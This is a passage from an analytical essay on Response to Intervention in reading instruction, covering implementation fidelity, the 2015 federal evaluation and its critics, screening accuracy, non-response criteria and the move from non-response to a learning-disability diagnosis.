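Fidelity covers whether the teacher did what the programme calls for (adherence) and how well she did it (quality). A teacher can follow every step of a lesson and still fail to correct wrong answers.

Observers usually measure adherence by sitting in on a lesson with a checklist of, say, 20 steps and ticking the ones that happen. Eighteen ticks make 90%, but the two missing steps may be the ones in which each child reads aloud and gets corrected. Teachers also tend to stick closer to the plan when somebody is watching. And a few visits are a small sample. If a teacher cuts a third of her lessons short, there is a 44% chance that two lessons picked at random will both be complete. Some schools send a second observer to see whether the two agree, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two people who tick every box without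 paying attention will agree perfectly.

Taping every session and reviewing some of the tapes, as the Albany researchers did, solves part of the problem, since the tutor need not know in advance which lessons someone will review. But it takes a lot of staff time, and an ordinary school may have nobody to listen to the tapes.

Logs are inexpensive and cover every lesson, but the person whose work is in question fills them in, and she may complete the whole week's entries on Friday afternoon. Attendance registers are harder to get wrong, though a child can be present and take in very little. Timetabled minutes are the easiest to report and probably the most misleading, because they include the time children spend walking to the room and settling down.

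Small losses of teaching time also multiply. Suppose a school schedules four 30-minute sessions a week for 15 weeks, which is 30 hours. If staff absences and assemblies cancel 10% of the sessions, the child misses 15% of the rest, and each session contains 25 minutes of actual teaching, the child receives about 19 hours.

30 hours × 0.90 × 0.85 × (25 ÷ 30) = 19.1 hours

None of those figures is alarming on its own, but together they mean the child has had less than two thirds of the planned help. A school average would not show this, since another child in the same group may never have missed a day.

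Quality is the hardest part to measure. An observer can rate how quickly a teacher corrects mistakes or how many chances each child gets to answer, but raters need training and may disagree. Their ratings are useful only if children learn more from the teachers who score well.

The easiest method is to ask the school whether it is following the programme, but the federal evaluation shows that you may learn little from the answer. Its survey described RTI as a multistep approach to early and increasingly intensive help, with monitoring, and 86% of the experienced schools reported that they had "fully implemented" it, against 56% of the comparison schools. Yet only about a fifth of the experienced schools gave the help purely as a supplement for children who were behind. The schools weren't necessarily exaggerating, because the survey's definition didn't mention extra time. But a reader who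 took "fully implemented" to mean that struggling children got additional teaching would often have been wrong.

The evaluators had picked these schools partly because they screened every child at least twice a year, but only 83% reported doing so when surveyed about 2011–12. Either some schools had stopped screening that often or one of their two answers was wrong.

Researchers do not always check fidelity directly either. Balu and colleagues surveyed staff but observed no lessons, and they say they cannot describe the quality of the interventions or how well these fitted the classroom curriculum. They also could not link the groups in the survey to individual children, so they don't know exactly what help any child received. They note that schools had no single version of RTI to follow.

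### A fixed programme or one adapted to the child

What counts as fidelity depends on the kind of intervention. In the standard approach, the school gives every child with a similar difficulty the same programme, often scripted, for a set number of weeks. In the adapted approach, usually called problem-solving, a team works out what seems to be holding each child back, chooses teaching to match and changes it if progress is too slow.

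A fixed programme makes a lack of progress much easier to interpret. Observers know which steps to look for, trials of the programme give some idea of how many children usually respond, and a school can compare a child with others who had the same lessons. Most of the research also concerns this approach, because researchers in the 27 studies tended to choose a specific curriculum and train people to use it. Fixed programmes are therefore better tested, though not necessarily better.

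A child may fail because the programme doesn't suit them. The Equity Alliance, an education group at Stanford University, objects that children who don't respond to a programme often get more of the same failed approach in a smaller group, and that schools then treat the poor fit between the child and the teaching as evidence of disability. This objection is serious because a phonics programme does little for a child whose main trouble is vocabulary, even when it is delivered perfectly.

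Adapting the teaching deals with the poor fit but weakens the evidence in other ways. A team that tries four things in a semester may give none of them long enough to work. The choices also depend on the team's skill, so a child may make no progress because the team chose the wrong things to try. And checking that the teaching was delivered as designed shows little if the design changes every month.

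Schools can combine a fixed programme with some tailoring, as the Albany tutors did by adapting part of each session within a fixed outline. A school could start with a fixed programme, run it for a stated number of weeks, and write down in advance what result would lead it to change the programme and what it would try next. Fidelity then means that staff followed the programme while it lasted and the rule about when to change it. This seems the best available choice for a school that may later have to justify a diagnosis, although it is slower than going straight to a tailored plan.

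The federal evaluation gives only a hint of which approach schools were using. In the schools that helped only children below grade level, 89% of the first-grade intervention groups worked on phonics, but at least 70% worked on each of vocabulary, comprehension, fluency and hearing the sounds in words. That looks more like a general reading lesson than a lesson aimed at a particular weakness. But the survey didn't ask how long the groups spent on each skill, so a group that spent 25 minutes on phonics and 5 on everything else would have given the same answers as one that divided its time evenly.

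### What the 2015 evaluation measured

To find out whether the extra help worked, the evaluators used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares children just on either side of the cut score. Suppose a school gives extra help to children who score 30 or less on the fall screening test. A child who scores 30 and a child who scores 31 read about equally well in September, but only the first gets help. If spring reading scores rise smoothly with fall scores except for a sudden jump at 30, the help is the most likely cause. When schools stick to their cut scores, this can be nearly as convincing as a randomised experiment.

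The schools didn't stick to them entirely. In first grade they left about 12% of the children at or below the cut in Tier 1, and put about 10% of those above it into Tier 2 or 3 anyway. The evaluators therefore made two estimates. One compares children by where the cut score should have put them, and the other adjusts for where the schools actually put them. For the broad reading test in first grade, the estimate by cut score was −0.13 standard deviations. A rough version of the adjustment divides this by the difference in the share of children placed in help on the two sides of the cut:

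−0.13 ÷ (0.88 − 0.10) = −0.17

The evaluators' fuller calculation gave the same answer. Their results for all the tests were as follows, in standard deviations, with p-values in brackets.

| Grade and test | By cut score | By actual placement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade 1, comprehensive reading | −0.13 (below 0.001) | −0.17 (0.002) |
| Grade 1, word reading | −0.12 (0.002) | −0.11 (0.057) |
| Grade 2, word reading | +0.04 (0.298) | +0.10 (0.084) |
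| Grade 3, state reading test | −0.01 (0.722) | −0.01 (0.823) |

First graders gain about 1.52 standard deviations in reading over a year, so a loss of 0.17 is about a tenth of a year's learning. The loss in word reading narrowly missed statistical significance when estimated by actual placement, the measure the evaluators focus on. It was significant when estimated by cut score, so it would be a mistake to say that the harm showed up on one test and not the other. Grades 2 and 3 showed no significant effects. Many of those older children had already been in RTI schools for a year or more, so their estimates measure the effect of one more year of help.

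The estimated effect on first-grade comprehensive reading varied widely among schools, from −1.18 to +0.53. Of the 119 schools with first-grade results, 15 had significantly negative effects and 4 had significantly positive ones. Chance alone would produce about 3 of each, so it may explain the 4 positive results but probably not all 15 negative ones. A school's results in one grade also barely predicted its results in another, with correlations of 0.15 or less. A school's general reputation for running RTI well therefore can't show that a particular child was taught adequately.

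### Why it speaks only for children near the cut

The design compares children just above and just below a cut score, so its estimate holds only for children near that score. A child who scored 5 when the cut score was 30 had no similar child on the other side to be compared with. The evaluators warn that it would be misleading to conclude from their results that intensive help is wrong for the children furthest behind. The estimate is relevant to whether a school should move its cut score up or down a little.

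The restriction matters even more because the cut scores in the 30 schools that used the nonsense-word test fell between the 39th and 63rd percentiles. Many of the children whose results determine the estimate were therefore close to average, and few of them would have been candidates for a diagnosis of learning disability. So the evaluation provides very little evidence about the children who matter most for diagnosis.

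One partial exception is that first graders near the cutoff who already had a special-education plan, or who were old for their grade, seemed to lose more on the comprehensive test than other children. The evaluators suggest that the help may not have met these children's needs. The plans could be for any disability, and the pattern didn't hold across every grade and test, so this is a lead for others to follow up.

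### The replies

The evaluation upset supporters of RTI. In *Critique of the National Evaluation of Response to Intervention* (2017), Douglas and Lynn Fuchs of Vanderbilt University object that the evaluators asked a very narrow question and measured the effect of being designated for help, not of receiving it. They also object that many of the schools were not doing RTI in a way that research or policy supports. They conclude that schools might do better with something simpler.

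The evaluation was narrow, but the evaluators had already written that nobody could draw conclusions about the RTI system as a whole from their findings. The point about designation is partly right. The adjusted estimates do use the tier in which the school actually placed each child, but the evaluators had no record of the lessons that children placed in Tier 2 received. The point about poor implementation is the strongest, and the figures on displaced core lessons support it.

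Douglas Fuchs went further in Vanderbilt University's *A simpler structure, better implementation may be part of the solution* (2017), a news article about the critique. He called the evaluation's methods "fundamentally flawed" and said that the reading results could not be taken at face value, while the data on implementation were easier to interpret. But the reading results seem more reliable than the implementation data. They come from tests and a well-understood design, and they barely changed when the evaluators tried other versions of the analysis. The implementation data come from asking staff what they did. Fuchs also argued that a two-tier system would let more schools deliver the important parts with fidelity, since many are "struggling just to make Tier 1 work". That is plausible, but the evaluation didn't compare two tiers with three, so it can't support the idea directly.

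Fletcher defends the design in general as a strong one, close to a randomised trial. He attacks the way it worked out here, and some of his figures don't match the evaluators':

- He writes that 59% of the treatment group got only adjusted Tier 1 services. In the evaluation, 59% is the share of all first graders whom schools placed in Tier 1. Of the children at or below the cut, 88% went into Tier 2 or 3.
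- He says roughly half the schools monitored progress with timed reading of text. The evaluators report that over 90% used tests of oral reading fluency, about three times a month.
- He puts the extra teaching time for children below the cut at about 6 minutes. There was no significant difference in intervention time in the schools that served every level, but in both kinds of school the weaker readers had 27 to 39 more minutes a week of small-group teaching during core lessons.

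His main argument still holds after these corrections. Schools described their own practice, nobody checked the descriptions, and in many schools the intervention replaced core teaching when it should have added to it.

It is harder to say whether this explains the negative result. Fletcher also argues that the design's assumptions failed because many children above the cut got intervention too. But if both groups got similar help, the difference between them should shrink towards zero, not become negative. Lost core lessons could make it negative, because a child who misses 160 minutes of good classroom teaching for 160 minutes with a less experienced adult may well end up behind. In the schools that gave intervention at every level, paraprofessionals (classroom assistants) taught 37% of the first-grade groups below grade level and reading specialists taught 14%.

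The evaluators looked for evidence of displacement in their data and did not find it. Schools that held more of their groups outside core time had slightly better results in first grade, but the association was not significant. Nor was there a significant association for schools that served every reading level. This was a weak test because it compared whole schools, relied on the same surveys and was part of a study not designed to detect such differences. Displacement therefore remains a possible explanation, as do three others that the evaluators name but could not examine: schools picked the wrong children, the help did not match what the children near the cutoff needed, or it did not fit with the classroom lessons.

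*Too Much, Too Soon* (2017) is a reply by Russell Gersten, who had worked on the evaluation, with Madhavi Jayanthi and Joseph Dimino. It discusses the strengths and weaknesses of the evaluation's design and uses rigorous trials of particular reading interventions to address several questions the evaluation left unanswered. This is sensible, because the trials show that small-group help can work when researchers choose and supervise it, while the evaluation shows that help under the same name may not give a child near the cutoff any advantage when schools run it themselves.

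In diagnosis, a semester spent in Tier 2 is therefore weak evidence that a child was taught adequately, even at a school with years of RTI experience.

### A better trial, without results so far

We should learn much more from a newer federal study, *Impact Evaluation of Training in Multi-Tiered Systems of Support for Reading*. ("Multi-tiered systems of support" is a broader name for arrangements like Response to Intervention.) The study belongs to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the Department of Education, and has a budget of about $41 million. Researchers randomly assigned about 140 schools either to one of two packages of training and support or to carry on as usual. Teachers in Grades 1 and 2 received the training from 2021–22 to 2023–24.

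Several features of the study address complaints about the 2015 evaluation. It assigned schools to groups at random, so the results can apply to struggling readers in general, not only to those near a cut score. The researchers observed lessons in both Tier 1 and Tier 2, and plan to check whether schools that carried out the training more faithfully got better results. One of the two packages uses the extra help to teach parts of the classroom curriculum in advance, and the other uses a separate curriculum with lessons tailored to the child's needs. Comparing them should help clarify the problems of fit and alignment, although it isn't a clean contrast between scripted and adapted teaching. The study also covers which children end up in special education.

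The department paused the work in February 2025 and resumed it that August. The contract runs until November 2028, and the institute has not yet listed any findings.

### Records that would satisfy a sceptic

A reviewer who doubts that a child was well taught will want records about that child, since averages for the school prove so little. Most of them cost little if the school keeps them as it goes along, and are almost impossible to reconstruct a year later. A convincing file would contain:

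- the fall and winter scores of the child's whole class, with those of similar classes;
- a test from before the intervention showing which skill the child lacked, and the study that gave the school reason to expect this programme to teach that skill at this age;
- a log of every session, with the date, the start and end times, the adult, the number of children in the group, the lesson covered and whether the child was there;
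- a note of what the rest of the class was doing at that time;
- the results of several observations or recordings by somebody other than the teacher, chosen without warning, with a rating of quality as well as a checklist;
- the date of each change in the programme, the reason for it, and the rule that the school had set beforehand.

The reviewer should also ask how the other children in the same small group progressed. They had the same adult, lessons and timetable, so they provide a comparison that a checklist can't. In a group of four, if the other three caught up and this child didn't, despite good attendance, weak teaching is a less likely explanation. If none of the four made progress, the school has learned something about the group's lessons but very little about the child. Four children are too few to be conclusive, but a school that has run the same programme for several years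 will have dozens to compare.

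## Deciding who needs help and who has not responded

School staff have to choose which children get extra help and decide, some months later, which of them have not responded. Both decisions turn a range of scores into a yes or a no, and even careful staff will get some of them wrong. The error rate depends on the test, the cut score, and how many children in the school have a lasting difficulty.

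### How often a flag is right

To find out how accurate a screening test is, researchers give it to a large group of children, wait a year or more and see who struggles. They can then work out four quantities:

- Sensitivity = flagged children with a lasting difficulty ÷ all children with a lasting difficulty
- Specificity = unflagged children without a lasting difficulty ÷ all children without one
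- Base rate = children with a lasting difficulty ÷ all children
- Positive predictive value = flagged children with a lasting difficulty ÷ all flagged children

A parent of a flagged child wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the chance that the flag is right. It follows from the other three:

Positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

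Goodrich, Fitton and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Risk for Reading Difficulty among Spanish-English Speaking Students*, report that researchers often recommend a sensitivity of at least 0.90 and a specificity of at least 0.80 for early reading screens. Suppose a district uses a screen that just meets both standards on 1,000 children, 50 of whom have a lasting difficulty (these numbers are invented). It will flag 45 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950, so only about 19% of the children it flags will have a lasting difficulty.

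The district then gives all 235 flagged children extra help and applies a criterion for who has responded. Suppose the criterion has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 when staff deliver the help well. If they deliver it badly, many children who only needed good lessons will still be behind, so specificity might fall to 0.60.

| | Lasting difficulty | No lasting difficulty | Share of flags that are right |
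| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All children | 50 | 950 | |
| Flagged by the screen | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| Not responding, help delivered well | 38 | 19 | 67% |
| Not responding, help delivered badly | 38 | 76 | 33% |

So poor fidelity halves the share of flags that are right, although the test and the children are the same. Sensitivity would probably rise a little after bad lessons, because fewer children with a lasting difficulty would catch up, but even if all 45 stayed behind, only 37% of the flags would be right. Even when the help is good, the district misses about 12 of the 50 children with a lasting difficulty, 5 at the screen and 7 afterwards.

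The calculation assumes that the errors of the two steps are independent, meaning that a child the screen wrongly flagged is no more likely to fail the response criterion than other children without a lasting difficulty. This is probably false, because a child who panics at timed tests or is still learning English may do badly both times for the same reason. If 25% of the 190 wrongly flagged children failed the response criterion instead of 10%, there would be about 48 false positives, and only about 45% of the flags would be right. Using a different kind of test for each step should help a bit.

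The share of a screen's flags that are correct depends on the base rate as well as on the screen itself. In a district where 200 children in 1,000 had a lasting difficulty, the same screen would flag 180 of them and 160 others, so 53% of its flags would be correct.

### How many false positives to accept

Schools mostly set their screening tests to catch nearly every child who needs help. RTI Action Network's *Screening for Reading Problems in an RTI Framework* says most practitioners would put avoiding missed children first, though it finds little consensus on how many children a test can acceptably miss or wrongly flag.

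Reading Rockets, a website about teaching children to read, gives figures for a kindergarten letter-identification test. Researchers wanted to use it to predict which children would be among the bottom 20% of readers in first grade, and tried a strict and a lenient cut score. The figures below are per 1,000 children, with the two missing counts filled in by subtraction.

| | Strict: 100 flagged | Lenient: 250 flagged |
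| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, later struggled | 60 | 118 |
| Flagged, did not struggle | 40 | 132 |
| Not flagged, later struggled | 131 | 73 |
| Not flagged, did not struggle | 769 | 677 |
| Sensitivity | 31% | 62% |
| Specificity | 95% | 84% |
| Flags that were right | 60% | 47% |

The test missed 131 of 191 struggling readers, or 69%, with the strict cut score and 38% with the lenient one. Neither cut score comes close to the recommended sensitivity of 0.90. The article describes the improvement as a fall from 15% to 11% in the share of struggling readers missed, which understates both the problem and the gain. Those percentages look more like the share of *unflagged* children who went on to struggle.

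Researchers disagree about how much false positives matter. Goodrich and colleagues cite the argument that a wrongly flagged child will soon do well in Tier 2 and can return to ordinary lessons, having lost little. Fuchs, Fuchs and Compton (2012), in *Smart RTI*, argue that tutoring children who don't need it is expensive and gets in the way of tutoring those who do. The 2015 federal evaluation supports them, since the extra help in its schools often replaced core lessons. A false positive does little harm only if the help is added to normal lessons and somebody soon checks whether the child still needs it.

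A screening test can also be more accurate for some groups of children than for others. Goodrich and colleagues followed 220 Spanish-English bilingual children in South Carolina and Texas from kindergarten to the end of first grade. They counted children as having a reading difficulty only if they read poorly in their stronger language, because a low score in English alone may just mean little exposure to English. The speed of naming letters in English was an accurate screen for children taught in both languages, but none of the tests was accurate for children taught only in English.

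The same paper cites a study of another widely used screen, which had a sensitivity of 0.59 and a specificity of 0.90 for English learners. In the invented district, a screen with those rates would find about 30 of the 50 children with a lasting difficulty and wrongly flag 95 others. It would look better than the original screen if the district counted only false positives, but it would miss four times as many children with a lasting difficulty.

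### Testing again before giving help

After one high blood-pressure reading, doctors usually take more readings or send the patient for a more accurate and expensive test before starting treatment. Fuchs and colleagues want schools to do the same, using a quick test for everyone to rule out the children who are clearly fine, and a longer test for the rest to decide who gets help.

The main example from Fuchs and colleagues began with 783 first graders in 42 classrooms. The researchers followed 195 of the lowest scorers on two quick tests, one of reading words and one of naming letters, to fifth grade. By then 36 had a reading disability, defined as a standard score below 86 in passage comprehension. A school that relied on the quick tests would have tutored all 195 children, 159 of them needlessly. With a longer set of tests added in the fall of first grade, Fuchs and colleagues say, the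 school would have tutored 65 children, 29 of them needlessly.

This comparison probably makes the longer tests look better than they are. The researchers counted children as free of disability only if they scored above 91 in fifth grade, so those who scored between 86 and 91 belonged to neither group. Subtracting 36 from 195 treats all of them as false positives. *Collective screening tools for early identification of dyslexia*, which describes the same study, gives the specificities of four of the models that the researchers tried, and all four are consistent with a group of 98 children without a disability. For the model that combined the longer tests with the children's reading in December, a sensitivity of 91.7% means it identified 33 of the 36 children with a disability, and a specificity of 67.3% means 32 false positives among the 98, for a total of exactly 65.

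If this reconstruction is right, the longer tests missed three children with a disability and removed about two thirds of the false positives, not four fifths, which is still a large reduction.

The longer tests covered rapid naming, skill with the sounds of words, understanding of spoken language, and non-verbal reasoning. A model based only on how well the children were reading in December, after weekly tests since the fall, had a specificity of just 26.5%. Adding the cognitive tests "greatly improved" it. This is a little awkward for a method that grew out of objections to IQ tests, but the outcome was passage comprehension in fifth grade, which depends heavily on spoken language, so it isn't surprising that an early test of spoken language helped to predict it. Predicting who will struggle in four years is also a different task from judging whether a child has learned from a semester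 of teaching.

A cheaper option is to watch the flagged children for a few weeks in ordinary lessons. The Texas Center for Learning Disabilities recommends four to eight weeks of progress monitoring (short, frequent tests), followed by a decision based on both the child's level and rate of growth. Fuchs and colleagues describe a supporting 2010 study in which Compton and others tested 485 children in the fall of first grade. Of the 355 still available at the end of second grade, 54 read poorly. Six weeks of monitoring with word lists significantly reduced false positives. Having the children read passages aloud did not, perhaps because many first graders can hardly read a passage in the fall, so the test separates few of them.

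The same study had success with dynamic assessment, almost a miniature version of RTI, in which the examiner teaches the child something new and records how much help the child needs. In a study of third-grade mathematics, Fuchs and others taught three algebra skills to 122 children individually, in 45-minute sessions. Adding this session after a group test resulted in 21 fewer false positives than the group test alone. A child who arrives at school knowing little but learns quickly will do badly on an ordinary test and well on a dynamic assessment.

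Monitoring weak readers before giving them extra help can hold back their reading, however. Al Otaiba, Connor and colleagues, in *To Wait in Tier 1 or Intervene Immediately*, ran a randomised experiment with 522 first graders in 34 classrooms. In one group, everyone began in Tier 1, and after eight weeks the children who needed it moved to Tier 2 and later, if necessary, to Tier 3. In the other, weak readers went straight to Tier 2 or Tier 3 at the start of the year. The children who didn't have to wait read better in the spring, by 0.31 standard deviations, according to the Texas Center for Learning Disabilities' *To Wait in Tier I or Intervene Immediately?* (2015). That is a sizeable effect, given that only the timing of the help differed. It seems best to use the weeks of monitoring for children near the cut score and not for those far below it, who are the least likely to have been misidentified.

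Compton, Gilbert and colleagues (2012), in *Accelerating chronically unresponsive children to tier 3 instruction*, asked whether some children could skip Tier 2. They gave 14 weeks of small-group help to 129 first graders who had not responded to classroom teaching, after which 33 counted as non-responders. The researchers then tried to predict who those 33 would be, adding information in order of how hard it was to collect. Screening, response to classroom teaching and standard tests were enough without data from Tier 2, so a school could send some children directly to Tier 3.

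It is less clear whether this would help them, because Tier 3 has to offer something that Tier 2 doesn't. *Efficacy of a first‐grade responsiveness‐to‐intervention prevention model for struggling readers* (Gilbert, Compton and colleagues, 2013) reports a related trial in which 45 children who had not responded to Tier 2 were randomly assigned either to more of it or to Tier 3, which was more frequent and one-to-one. The trial found no difference between the two groups. With so few children, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives no support to the idea that more of the same programme is a real change of treatment.

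### Four ways to judge a response

After the help ends, the school needs a rule for deciding who has responded. Write *L* for the child's reading score at the end and *b* for the weekly growth rate, which is the slope of a straight line through the progress-monitoring scores. For a comparison group of typical readers, *M* is the average and *S* the standard deviation of each. The number *k* sets how far below average a child has to be. Barth, Stuebing and colleagues (2008), in *Agreement among response to intervention criteria for identifying responder status*, list values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 that researchers have used. A child is a non-responder under each of the common rules if:

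- Final level: *L* is below a set percentile on a nationally normed test, often the 30th
- Benchmark: *L* is below a fixed target, such as 40 words read correctly per minute
- Growth rate: *b* < *M*(*b*) − *k* × *S*(*b*)
- Dual discrepancy: *b* < *M*(*b*) − *k* × *S*(*b*), and also *L* < *M*(*L*) − *k* × *S*(*L*)

Cara, an invented first grader, reads 8 words a minute when her extra help starts. She gains 1.4 words a week for 20 weeks and finishes at 36. On an untimed word-reading test, she scores at the 32nd percentile. Typical readers in her grade finish at 60 words a minute, with a standard deviation of 20, and gain 1.8 words a week, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

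| Criterion | Cut score | Cara | Responded? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final level | 30th percentile | 32nd | Yes |
| Benchmark | 40 words a minute | 36 | No |
| Growth rate, *k* = 1 | 1.2 words a week | 1.4 | Yes |
| Dual discrepancy, *k* = 1 | 1.2 a week and 40 a minute | 1.4 and 36 | Yes |
| Growth rate, *k* = 0.5 | 1.5 words a week | 1.4 | No |
| Dual discrepancy, *k* = 0.5 | 1.5 a week and 50 a minute | 1.4 and 36 | No |

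Cara is the same in every row. Her case also shows a weakness in the growth rule. At *k* = 1 the school would record that she had responded, even though she went from 16 words a minute behind typical readers to 24 behind.

The argument for measuring growth is that a child who starts far behind and learns quickly is benefiting from the teaching, even if the final score is still low. Barth and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which many of the children who missed the 40-word benchmark had above-average growth. Dual discrepancy would not classify those children as non-responders, nor would it classify a child who reads well enough but improves slowly as one. *The importance of measuring growth in response to intervention models* (Schatschneider, Wagner and Crawford, 2008) calls the importance of growth a core assumption of RTI.

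But growth may help little in predicting how a child will do once the school knows the child's final level. In *Predicting First-Grade Reading Performance from Kindergarten Response to Tier 1 Instruction* (2011), among children who reached a satisfactory level in kindergarten, those with steeper growth were *less* likely to do well in first grade. If two children finish at the same level, the one who grew faster must have started lower, and a low start is a bad sign.

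A school that judges response by growth alone might also send children with mild reading problems to more intensive reading lessons ahead of children who gained more and still read worse. Lorusso, Borasio and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Response to Neuropsychological Intervention in Developmental Dyslexia*, looked back at 145 Italian children with dyslexia who had 32 sessions of a clinical treatment. They counted a child as a non-responder if scores improved by less than 0.25 standard deviations, a quarter of the average gain. The non-responders in reading tended to be children whose reading was only mildly impaired and whose writing was much worse. These children had less catching up to do in reading.

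### How well the rules agree

Barth and colleagues report a 2004 comparison by Fuchs, Fuchs and Compton in which the share of children counted as non-responders varied sixfold with the criterion. It was 1.4% when non-responders were children who did not reach a normal level, 3.5% when they were children in the slower half for growth, and 8.4% when they were children who did not reach a benchmark.

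Barth and colleagues then made a much bigger comparison, reanalysing data on 399 first graders from six Texas schools. Most were at risk of reading difficulty, and 101 were typical readers. About half of the children had received 40 minutes of teaching in groups of three every day for 30 weeks. The researchers applied rules that differed in the test, the cut score and whether they used level or growth, and compared the rules in pairs. The share of children counted as non-responders ranged from 2% to 70%, depending on the rule.

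To measure agreement they used kappa, which allows for the agreement that would happen by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers took 0.40 as the minimum, and only 136 of the 808 comparisons reached it. Simple percentages make agreement look higher because most children respond under any rule. At the strictest cut score, for instance, a test of reading single words and a test of comprehension gave the same result for about 97% of the children. But of the children identified as non-responders by at least one of the tests, only 35% were identified by both.

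The highest kappa was 0.88, between dual discrepancy and the 40-word benchmark. Both criteria used the same timed passages, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

These results may exaggerate the problem. The teaching worked well, so there were few real non-responders to agree about, and kappa tends to be low when one group is very small. The comparison group was also unusually strong, with average scores above the 80th percentile nationally on some tests, so a child could score well below it and still be an average reader. That helps explain how a growth rule could identify 54% of the children as non-responders. But a real school may well have an unusual comparison group too.

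### Why they disagree

Response to teaching varies continuously, as reading skill does, so measurement error moves children across the cutoff, just as it did with the IQ gap. The rules for identifying non-responders would agree better if children fell into two clearly separate groups.

Poor agreement between two rules doesn't have to mean that one of them is badly designed. Suppose two good reading tests correlate at 0.8, and a school uses each to identify the lowest-scoring 100 of 1,000 children. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 56 children will be on both lists and 88 will be on only one. Kappa is about 0.5, which is similar to many of the better results in the Texas data. *Agreement and Coverage of Indicators of Response to Intervention* (Fletcher, Stuebing and Barth, 2014) used a statistical simulation to study causes of disagreement other than badly designed rules, and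 also compared final-level and dual-discrepancy rules after a Tier 2 intervention.

Different cut scores increase the disagreement about which children to identify. If one rule identifies 5% of children and another 54%, most of the second group cannot be in the first. Barth and colleagues found that the cut score affected a child's classification more than any other choice they examined.

Growth rates have a special problem, because a slope estimated from a few short tests is mostly noise. Suppose that a child's score on any given day differs from their true level by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8 words a minute. For *n* weekly tests, the standard error of the slope is:

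8 ÷ √(*n*(*n*² − 1) ÷ 12)

| Weekly tests | Standard error of the growth rate (words per week) | Standard error of the average score (words per minute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.91 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 1.5 |

After six weeks, the error in the growth rate is larger than a typical child's growth rate, so a few weeks of monitoring after a screen probably helps mainly because averaging several scores gives a more accurate estimate of the child's level. Even after 20 weeks, Cara's growth rate of 1.4 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.0, which includes both cut scores in the table and the average for typical readers.

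Finally, the tests measure different skills. In the Texas data, 5% of the children could sound out nonsense words adequately but had trouble reading real words, alone or in passages, and 4% had trouble only with comprehension. A rule based on one of these skills will miss a child who has trouble only with another.

### How far more testing helps

A school can calculate a confidence interval for Cara's final score of 36 instead of comparing the score directly with the benchmark of 40. Based on the same 20 tests, the interval runs from about 29 to 43. Because this range includes 40, the result is undecided, and the school should continue the help and keep testing. For a child who finished at 20, the interval would be entirely below 40, so the school could decide. This method makes the decision less arbitrary for children near the benchmark, but more of them have to wait for an answer.

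Barth and colleagues strongly support the common recommendation to use several tests, but the number of children identified depends on how the school combines the results. In their data, half of the children fell below the cut score on at least one of five end-of-year tests, and only 4% fell below on all five. One reason so many children failed at least one test was a badly set benchmark. The 40-word target seems to have come from easier passages, and 14% of the children failed only that one. With three broader measures, one each for word reading, fluency and comprehension, the researchers would have identified 10% of the children, which they thought reasonable.

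Repeating the decision also reduces false positives. RTI Action Network lists a method that gave children up to 30 weeks of help, checked them every ten weeks, and counted them as non-responders only if they missed the criteria all three times. If errors were independent, requiring a second failure after another round of good help would cut the invented district's false positives from 19 to about 2, but it would also cut the number of children correctly identified from 38 to about 33. The errors won't be independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

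Barth and colleagues suggest that a group of experts weighing several kinds of evidence may be more reliable than any formula, but they admit that nobody had tested this. They also warn that schools could end up using response to teaching as mechanically as they once used the IQ gap, with the same statistical faults.

Defenders of RTI can fairly reply that every method with a cut score has these faults, and that a school with limited money has to set a cutoff somewhere. Early mistakes also do less harm under RTI. If a school wrongly puts a child in Tier 2, the child gets some extra reading lessons, and staff can correct the mistake in a few weeks. So it makes sense to set a lenient cut score for giving help and a much stricter one for concluding that a child has a disability.

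Staff should also keep checking the children who responded. In the trial by Gilbert and colleagues, only 53% of the children who responded to Tier 2 in first grade were reading in the normal range by third grade. A school that stops testing children after one good result in the spring of first grade will miss many who need help again later.

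## Moving from non-response to a diagnosis without undue delay

If a child still scores well below the benchmark after good, documented extra help, the child clearly needs more help. But federal law requires a full evaluation before anyone decides whether the child has a disability. Researchers have argued since 2004 about what that evaluation should contain. A child can lose most of a school year waiting for it.

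### What the team does next

The school first needs the parents' written consent. Fletcher and Miciak (2019) summarise the requirements for the evaluation in *The Identification of Specific Learning Disabilities*, and these leave the team a good deal of freedom. The team must use several kinds of evidence, including what the parents know, and cover every area related to the suspected disability. Any tests must be sound, and staff must give them in the child's own language. But the team starts by reviewing the data it already has, and it may not need new standardised tests.

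A good RTI file can supply much of the evaluation, but the school must still rule out causes other than poor teaching. It can check hearing and vision in an afternoon. It is much harder to judge whether a difficulty is *primarily* the result of emotional trouble, poverty or limited English, since a child may have one of these and a reading disability too. Anxiety or long absences would normally hold a child back in mathematics as well as in reading, so a child who does well in one and badly in the other probably has a narrower problem. For a child still learning English, the best comparison is with classmates who have had about as much exposure to the language.

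Someone also has to observe the child in an ordinary lesson. Federal regulations let the team use an observation made before the referral or send one of its members to do one afterwards. An observation can reveal things that scores miss, such as a child who copies every answer from a neighbour or who cannot follow spoken instructions.

The team then writes a report. If the child went through RTI, the report must describe the teaching strategies staff used and the data they collected, and document that the school told the parents about their right to request an evaluation. Each member certifies whether they agree with the conclusion, and anyone who disagrees writes a separate statement.

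A useful record of Tier 2 help describes the lessons, the child's attendance and progress, and the progress of the other children in the group. For Dan, an invented second grader, it could say that between September and December he attended 44 of 52 half-hour lessons on blending sounds, in a group of three, and went from reading 9 words a minute to 21 while the other two children reached 38 and 44. A reader can tell from this that Dan had 22 hours of help and that the same lessons worked for the other two children. An entry such as "Tier 2 in the fall, insufficient progress" leaves out both facts.

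### The case for stopping there

Some people think Dan's file is already enough for a diagnosis. He reads badly, and teaching that worked for other children has not worked for him. The diagnosis is meant to get him specialised teaching, which he evidently needs. Another test would be worth his time only if the result could change the decision or the teaching, and they think a battery of cognitive tests usually changes neither. Fletcher and colleagues compared four approaches to assessment in 2005 and found the strongest evidence for combining low achievement with response to teaching.

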